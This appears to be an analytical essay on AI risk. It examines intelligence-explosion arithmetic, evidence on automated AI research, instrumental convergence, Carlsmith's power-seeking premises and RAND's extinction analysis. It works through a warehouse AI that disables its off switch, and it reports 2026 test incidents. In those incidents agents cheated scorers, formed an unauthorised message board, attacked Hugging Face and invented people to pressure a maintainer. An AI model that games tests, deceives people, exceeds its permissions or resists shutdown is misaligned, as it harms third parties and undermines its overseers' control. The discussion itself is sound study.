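Simple arithmetic can test Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose each improvement in AI is *r* times as large as the one before. If the first gain is 1 unit and *r* is 0.5, the later gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total, including the first gain, never exceeds 2 units, however long the process continues. For any *r* below 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *r*) units, but if *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

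| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | None |

So Good's inference needs an extra premise, that *r* is at least 1 and stays there for long enough. This would be hard to judge from the first few rounds. After five rounds, an *r* of 1.1 has produced only about 50% more than an *r* of 0.9, although the first process will grow without limit and the second will level off.

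AI could still far surpass human ability with an *r* below 1. If *r* is 0.9, feedback makes the total gain ten times the first one, which could be enough. People and computer chips outside the loop also keep producing new gains. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind requires a large total gain, not an infinite one.

Growth without limit might also be very slow, because the model is expressed in rounds, not years. Barrat's Busy Child, which improves by 3 percent with every rewrite, has an *r* of exactly 1 if we measure gains in percentages. It is frightening mainly because each rewrite takes minutes. If each one took a year, the thousandfold increase would take more than two centuries.

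In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out how growth in capability depends on the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the "generation time". If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however quickly the gains grow. Mathematical models in which capability does become infinite usually treat improvement as continuous, which in effect assumes that a round takes no time.

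Ord illustrates the other possibility with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers are programs, so they now run twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. An unlimited number of doublings would take only four years in total (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), after which the speed would be infinite. This is the same series that kept the total small when *r* was 0.5, but here it adds up the time each doubling takes.

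Nobody expects this to happen in full. Ord points out that faster chips have required more and more labour and money, that factories take time to build, and that physics sets limits. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. But Ord's result rules out only infinite growth. Progress can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, if each system improves on the last by a larger percentage than before. A company that produced a new model every three months could far surpass human ability in a few years.

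The model also doesn't distinguish between having more AI systems and having more intelligent ones. Ord observes that recent work usually measures the efficiency of AI systems, which determines how many of them a company can run, because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. He says that such work really describes a "labour explosion". Vinge raised the problem in 1993, when he asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would add up to any human insight. Twenty million competent researchers might do a huge amount of research without having the ideas that a much more intelligent mind would have. But they could also work on making AI more intelligent, so Ord treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound.

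### Chalmers's defence and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI that exceeds us as far as we exceed mice. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

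The last step relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10 percent more intelligent can always design a successor that is at least another 10 percent more intelligent, then *r* is at least 1 when we measure gains in percentages. Chalmers thought the effect might well be stronger. He argued that Turing wasn't vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

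This appealing example is weak support for a general law. Turing worked at the start of computer science, when an exceptional person could still make fundamental discoveries with a pencil. The thesis must also hold for later, harder discoveries.

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The standard example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but economists have estimated that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Engineers used chips to help design later chips, and this still didn't produce runaway improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also report that steady progress has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

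His next objection is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI can speed up AI research. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but people still did the last tenth at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster, however clever the AI became. The last tenth might be running experiments, collecting data or deciding which questions are worth asking.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits, since chips can't shrink forever and computers need energy. He notes that performance often improves slowly even when computing power grows quickly. In chess, for example, roughly steady gains in playing strength have required exponential growth in computing power.

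These objections show that "unquestionably" is too strong, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that growth will accelerate for a long time. They don't show that *r* is below 1 for AI research in particular. The number of automated AI researchers might double every few months, which the number of human chip designers never could, and a workforce that grows fast enough can make up for ideas getting harder to find. Even a tenfold speed-up that ends at a bottleneck would fit ten years of progress into one. Physical limits must apply eventually, but nobody has shown that they apply near the human level. It would be surprising if they did, since the brain evolved under tight limits on size and energy that don't apply to a data centre.

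So the disagreement between Chalmers and Thorstad depends largely on numbers that neither of them had. Rough estimates of some of those numbers now exist.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also keeps an index of how much of its research and development AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this index rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

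This is a remarkable rise for five months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has reproduced them. The ratings also don't measure the speed of research. If a company handed a quarter of its research to AI, the remaining three quarters could still limit how fast the whole advanced.

Other figures suggest that AI increases the amount of code written more than it improves results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a company survey, Anthropic staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. All of these figures probably overestimate research progress, because people are poor judges of their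 own productivity and writing code is only part of research.

AI systems are also improving at the parts of research that involve judgement, though unevenly. Anthropic compared its models' choices of what to do next in an AI research project with those of human researchers. The models it released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. An automated system has written a machine-learning paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

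Claude's most striking gains are in making existing programs run faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* reports that Claude could speed up AI training code by a factor of about 3 in mid-2025 and later by a factor of 52. This kind of work suits AI because a computer can check the answer immediately. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these gains have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at half its full efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid on the easy parts and then stalls on the hard ones.

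### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. **How much more efficient AI becomes when research effort rises by 1 percent.** "Efficient" here means needing less computing power to reach a given capability. They put this number at 1, because both efficiency and research effort have been tripling each year.
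2. **How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one.
3. **How much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises by 1 percent.** They put this at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is greater than 1, so the second number has to be at least about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

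Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough guess at the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the present feedback even weaker.

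The product of the three numbers corresponds to *r* in the simple model. With their figures, it is about 0.56 (1 × 0.087 × 6.5). A 1 percent gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, with later gains shrinking toward zero. The 0.56 is a rough average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful, so the current value could well be higher.

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. A 1 percent gain in efficiency would then let a company run 1 percent more AI researchers, so the second and third numbers would together come to 1 instead of 0.56. The result would depend entirely on the first number, the return to research effort. They take their estimates of this return from a study of three areas of AI research, where the central values, between 1.2 and 1.9, are all above 1.

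One estimate of how quickly progress could then accelerate starts with efficiency doubling in four and a half months, about the recent pace. With average values from the same study, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which AI would advance more than ten times as fast as at the start, making as much progress in five weeks as it does in a year today.

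This is a serious possibility, but the only obstacle the calculation includes is that ideas get harder to find. The estimates are also very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90 percent range includes values below 1, for which progress would slow down. Computing power was growing rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them downward.

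Limited computing power may be the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an explosion from better software alone if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are a good guide to large ones, the obstacle is much less serious. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle this, and the companies may not either.

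The two papers agree more than their tones suggest. The feedback is probably too weak today but would probably be strong enough if AI did all the research and experiments didn't become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues, who cite the other paper, say newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

### The November 2026 evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR had spent eleven weeks with access to confidential research, staff interviews and data on unreleased models. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain. It found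 no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the next year, but it also found that AI couldn't yet make very large contributions to the main stages of training without people.

There are reasons to treat METR's central claim with caution, though none of them shows that it is wrong. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public version. The company said this evidence might help its competitors, but without it outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust. The study also appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, when news of an acceleration could have been worth a great deal to the company.

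*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that the 1.9 applies to "well-specified tasks". It also mentions sceptics who attribute the improvement to Anthropic's even faster growth in spending on computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that answers only part of the objection, because companies also use computing power for experiments and to run their AI researchers.

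Even if METR is exactly right, a doubled pace is not yet an explosion. Suppose people and new chips keep producing gains at a steady rate, and each gain leads to another *r* times as large. Feedback then multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5. Progress would become twice as fast and stay that way. METR's result is therefore consistent with an *r* well below 1, and it fits the estimate of 0.56 fairly well, but it would also fit the early stage of a runaway. The test is whether the pace keeps rising when the supply of people and chips does not.

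Anthropic thinks a larger change may be close. The same essay quotes a filing for the share offering, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

A runaway in AI research might still not produce the machine Good described, which surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, because the feedback loop requires only that AI be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in messier work might stay slow for lack of data. An AI with only these narrow abilities would not be the last invention people needed to make, though it might help design that invention.

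## Why would a more capable machine act against people?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends mostly on what people do to their forests. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the same position, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". In an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord makes the same argument using chimpanzees. Like Barrat, he thinks humans are in control because they are the most intelligent species.

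The analogy does show that one species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that isn't hostile to it, as in Barrat's example of the farmers and the field mice.

Human power over other animals is much weaker evidence about machines, because being more intelligent in some respect clearly isn't enough to be in control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He adds that a single human without any education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power owes a lot to culture. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* notes that insects live everywhere without being very intelligent, and that calculators are better at arithmetic than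 any person but don't control anything.

The most important difference is that the gorillas had no chance to steer human evolution, while developers choose what an AI system learns from and can test and change it before anyone uses it. They might do this badly. The analogy is also mostly about ability, so the second premise of Barrat's argument, which is about goals, needs a separate argument.

### Intelligence and goals

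The usual argument starts with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of making paperclips. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds that its only goal might be to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected this picture in 2019, arguing that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement, which would temper what a machine did. She is probably right that a very intelligent machine would understand human values, but understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. If its developers make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing rather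 than start trying to win.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that a typical AI system would have strange goals, and Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task might well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. The thesis undermines the hope that a wise enough machine would automatically be kind, but it isn't by itself a reason to be afraid.

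Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why a more capable machine would act against people. In 2008 Steve Omohundro counted self-preservation and the pursuit of resources among the "basic drives" of AI systems. Bostrom later developed the idea into a general thesis, and his list also includes more intelligence, better technology and keeping the same goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist a change to that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

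Most misbehaviour by an AI system would not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs a power grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town suffers, but the system isn't gaining power over anyone. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or if it resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid.

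A simple form of the behaviour appeared in an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding the hiders. They learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled them tended to win. This shows that an agent can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it. But the experiment was a small, competitive game, and nobody was trying to train the agents not to do this.

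### When does avoiding shutdown pay?

Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse for ten days and always does whatever it expects will get the most parcels shipped. It ships 100 a day. At the end of the fourth day, there is a 50 percent chance that the owners will turn it off. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect to ship 400 parcels in the first four days and 300 in the last six (half of 600), for a total of 700. Disabling the switch would take half of the first day and reduce shipments by 50 parcels, but the system would then ship 950 in total, so it disables the switch.

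This calculation does not require a fear of death. Ord makes the same point in Nautilus about systems that learn from rewards, which have reason enough to avoid being turned off because it would make a high reward harder to get.

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | If it disables the switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
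| As described | 700 | 950 | Disables it |
| It cares only about the first day's parcels | 100 | 50 | Leaves it alone |
| An equally good system would replace it, and the goal is parcels shipped by anyone | 1,000 | 950 | Leaves it alone |
| The replacement would ship only 80 a day | 940 | 950 | Disables it |
| Disabling works 60% of the time, and failure means immediate shutdown | 700 | 570 | Leaves it alone |
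| Disabling works 90% of the time | 700 | 855 | Disables it |
| Its goal counts touching the switch as a loss of 300 parcels | 700 | 650 | Leaves it alone |

The rows on whether disabling works show why a *more capable* machine might be more dangerous, even with the same goal and the same owners. Interfering with the switch serves the machine's goal only if it works more than about 74 percent of the time (700 ÷ 950), so a clumsy system would leave alone a switch that a skilful one would try to disable. The owners could therefore learn very little about the skilful system from the clumsy one's good behaviour.

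The penalty in the last row keeps the system from disabling the switch only while the chance of shutdown is below about 58 percent. Above that, the system does better by disabling the switch and accepting the penalty. A penalty large enough to outweigh any possible gain would work if developers could reliably put it into the system's goals.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to most agents to the claim that most agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow both separate these claims. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail.

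Carlsmith makes a good case that how much power people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they will cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligent machine might find power easy to get. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that seeking power would have few downsides for a machine is already guessing at its desires. He is right that a machine might mind things that we would never think of. But the downsides in his own example are time and the risk of failure, and greater ability reduces both for a very wide range of goals.

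Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about what it wants. He represents this by giving each possible outcome a random number for how much Sia wants it, without favouring any outcome in advance. He then proves that, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one protects its life and the other ends it.

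He does find some biases when there are more than two options or when choices come one after another:

- **Sia tends to keep its desires.** Suppose it can keep them and then choose prize *a* or *b*, or else accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes. If their values all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and two of the three involve keeping its desires. So it keeps them two times out of three.
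- **Sia tends to keep its options open.** Suppose it is offered one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will take the first prize only if it wants that prize more than all nine others, so it waits 90 percent of the time.
- **Sia tends to prefer actions with predictable results.** If an action is sure to lead to one outcome, that outcome might be one it wants very much. An action that could lead to many outcomes has an average value, and averages are less extreme.

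Gallow argues that these biases don't establish the goals on Bostrom's list. Improving its own intelligence might make Sia's future less predictable. Preferring more options doesn't imply a survival instinct either, because Sia might play Russian roulette if surviving a round were the only way to get more choices. He concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", and that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

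This is a serious objection to the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking, but it doesn't prove that Sia would be safe. If Sia had to choose between wiping out humanity and leaving it alone, a 50 percent chance of either would be terrible. Gallow also shows that if Sia can have desires about its own actions as well as their results, it has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any particular option out of three. With ten options, the minimum falls to about 0.2 percent. He argues that random desires don't make Sia *especially* likely to choose the worst option.

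Random desires also poorly describe the systems developers build. Sia, whose desires are random, might love a world with 1,000 parcels, hate one with 1,001 and love one with 1,002. A company that trains a system to ship parcels, make money or write working code is trying to give it a goal for which more is better, and resources usually help with goals like that. So instrumental convergence still holds as a narrower claim about the kinds of goals that training tends to produce. Gallow thinks the danger can't be settled "from the armchair", and that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems will actually have.

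There is also a dispute about whether a rational machine would protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler wrote with a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to pursue it. That may be right about rationality. But when the warehouse system decides whether to let its owners change its goal, its goal is still to ship parcels, and it can predict that the change would mean fewer parcels shipped. It could let them go ahead without being irrational, but stopping them would serve its current goal better.

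### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version of the argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. The argument doesn't depend on what a system with random goals would do. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

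| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
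| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10 percent. If the first two premises have already come true, the rest of his original numbers give about 10 percent (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95).

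Carlsmith called the numbers "unstable" and said they should be held lightly. When he used his most optimistic and most pessimistic values, the estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. The 5 percent estimate leaves out some dangers, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

His estimates are most useful for showing where he has doubts. He gives the third premise only 40 percent because training a system not to seek power might work quite well, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release. He also gives the fifth premise 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls short of ending human control. People would presumably fight back after that much damage, and they might win.

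### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what goals the systems will have.

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of random numbers. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the network slightly more likely to produce the desired output. AI Impacts notes that nobody builds the resulting mechanisms by hand, which is why the system is the black box that Barrat complains about. Nobody writes down the system's goal at any stage, so nobody can look it up afterwards.

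Training shapes behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose the warehouse system is trained in a building where a scanner at the door beeps as it counts each parcel that leaves. The system's goal might become shipping parcels, or it might become making the scanner beep. Its owners couldn't tell which as long as shipping a parcel was the only way to make the scanner beep. If the system later got control of the scanner, it could scan one parcel a million times.

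Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar provided energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a precedent and expect a superintelligence to end up with preferences at least as far from what its developers intended. In Yudkowsky's words, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

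The claim that developers can't specify or inspect a system's goals seems largely correct, and it is a good reason not to trust a very powerful system. But if nobody knows the system's goals, nobody knows that they are lethal, so the claim mainly supports uncertainty. MIRI replies, roughly, that a goal has to be very precise to leave room for people, and that training is a very imprecise way to instill one. The strength of this reply depends on how far the goals produced by training tend to be from the intended ones. Ord also thinks that any near-term attempt at alignment would produce only a flawed copy of human values, but he says in Nautilus that the flaws might be mostly harmless in some circumstances. He expects them to matter more as systems become more intelligent.

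Carlsmith's table shows how much stronger MIRI's claim is. For catastrophe to be more likely than not once such systems are in demand, his last four premises would need an average probability of about 84 percent, but he gave two of them 40 percent. Even with those higher probabilities, the conclusion would be that humanity is disempowered, and it would take a further argument to conclude that humanity goes extinct.

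The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can check whether a system wants the right thing and correct it when it doesn't, and nothing did this for humans as they evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever enough system could notice the checking and behave well until it no longer had to. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen, but describes it as a fairly specific kind of behaviour. The system would have to care about what happened after its release, have enough to gain from being released, and keep up the pretence while people were trying to detect it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether training produces goals that extend beyond a system's release.

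### Do trained systems have such drives?

Gary Marcus was right that the AI of 2013 had no such drives. Deep Blue never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. But Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can plan and that have enough information about their situation to identify obstacles to their plans. Deep Blue had information about chess positions but none about its power supply. Marcus and Barrat should both have expected the machines of 2013 to be harmless in this respect, so the fact that they were harmless wasn't much evidence for either side.

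A related objection is that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and machines have no such history. Steven Pinker jokes that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that this misses the point of instrumental convergence, which is that a machine could seek power as a means to other goals without craving it. But he thinks a similar objection is stronger. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately aim for machines that don't seek power, and this might turn out to be fairly easy.

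Today's AI systems give this objection some support. A chatbot takes its goal from the user's latest request and drops it when the user asks for something else. It seems to have no project of its own that a shutdown would interrupt, much like the warehouse system whose goal covers only the first day. Training could also produce systems that never consider certain plans, just as most people never consider murder.

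Carlsmith thinks it might be possible for a capable system with a flawed goal not to consider seeking power, but he calls this "a delicate dance". The system would have to understand how power works and pursue its goal skilfully, while consistently overlooking that power would help. People rarely consider murder, but that offers limited reassurance about AI, because murder doesn't usually get people what they want. Carlsmith expects that people in much more violent and lawless conditions, where it did, would consider it more often.

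A system can also do harm without any goal that outlasts its task. If the task takes ten days, the system has a goal for ten days, and anything that interferes with it during that time is an obstacle. Developers want AI agents that can work on hard problems for a long time without giving up. In 2026, some of these agents were given problems they couldn't solve, or thought they couldn't.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

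In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

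According to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), the trouble began when one agent decided it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators read what the agents had written to themselves as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular exercises, or passwords and computing infrastructure that the group could share. Many agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They mistakenly worried that the scorer would fail them if their cheating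 was obvious.

Some agents even ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. This is hard to explain by a drive to survive, but it fits instrumental convergence well enough, since an agent that values its existence only as a means should give it up when that serves its goal better. The agents sacrificed themselves for a group pursuing the same goal, much as the warehouse system wouldn't resist being replaced by an equally good one. If thousands of copies cooperate like this, however, turning one off may achieve very little.

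*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that, unlike others, refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a second set of incidents. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

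In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

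AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the task it had been given. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond what the testers intended. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the usual safety filters. They hadn't explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because they hadn't thought it necessary.

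It is hard to say how often any of this would happen outside tests. AISI doesn't know when its agents realised they were dealing with real people, and a system that thinks it is in a game may do things it otherwise wouldn't. The investigators at OpenAI looked at almost nothing outside one week in July, although OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. What agents write as they work may also not fully explain why they act. Still, these weren't isolated cases. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day as AISI.

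The incidents are good evidence that capable AI agents will sometimes pursue a task well beyond what anyone has permitted, and will acquire allies, passwords and computing resources to do it. No comparable evidence was available to Marcus in 2013. The incidents also show that agents can do this for something as trivial as a test score, so the argument doesn't depend on a machine having grand ambitions. But nobody found an agent that was trying to keep itself running for its own sake, or to gain lasting control over people. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass their test, and there is no sign that they had plans for afterwards.

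The incidents make Carlsmith's third premise more plausible, because two leading companies had built systems that were attractive to use and that sought power in ways nobody intended. The incidents caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. Carlsmith expected small failures to come before large ones and to make the large ones less likely if people responded, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training.

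Whether developers can fix the problem depends on its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded this kind of behaviour. If they had, OpenAI could change the rewards. It would be worse if the behaviour came from persistence in general, because persistence is much of what makes an agent worth paying for. The investigators called the model behind most of the attack the "highly-persistent internal model".

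## Could AI kill every human being, or end human control without doing so?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into one company and killed nobody. An AI system that set out to end the human species would have to kill more than eight billion people, who live on every continent and would do almost anything to stay alive. It could come very close and still fail:

| Share of 8.2 billion people killed | Survivors |
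|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, puts the smallest population that could revive the species at a few thousand people. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than a hundred times that many alive.

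The table is too optimistic about what happens to the survivors. If one person in 10,000 is immune, a city of a million would be left with 100 people and no electricity, food deliveries or doctors. Many of those survivors would die the next winter. But the table is also too pessimistic, because it assumes that the disease reaches everybody. People on remote islands would turn visitors away as soon as they heard the news, and whole communities might survive.

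Being dispersed helps most when the fates of different groups are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities, each large enough to restart the species and each with only a 1 percent chance of surviving. If their chances are independent, the probability that they all die is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they all live or die together, for example because they breathe the same atmosphere, that probability is 99 percent. So anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction, and not just an enormous catastrophe, has to explain why even the most remote communities would die, either because something changes the whole planet or because an attacker goes looking for them.

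### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published a RAND report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They examined whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, and left aside whether it would try.

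They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has over 12,000 warheads, but people are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and Vermeer writes that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* adds that, according to the report, safeguards in the command systems "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. Those safeguards could fail if a government gave AI a role in launch decisions, but a nuclear war would still most likely leave survivors.

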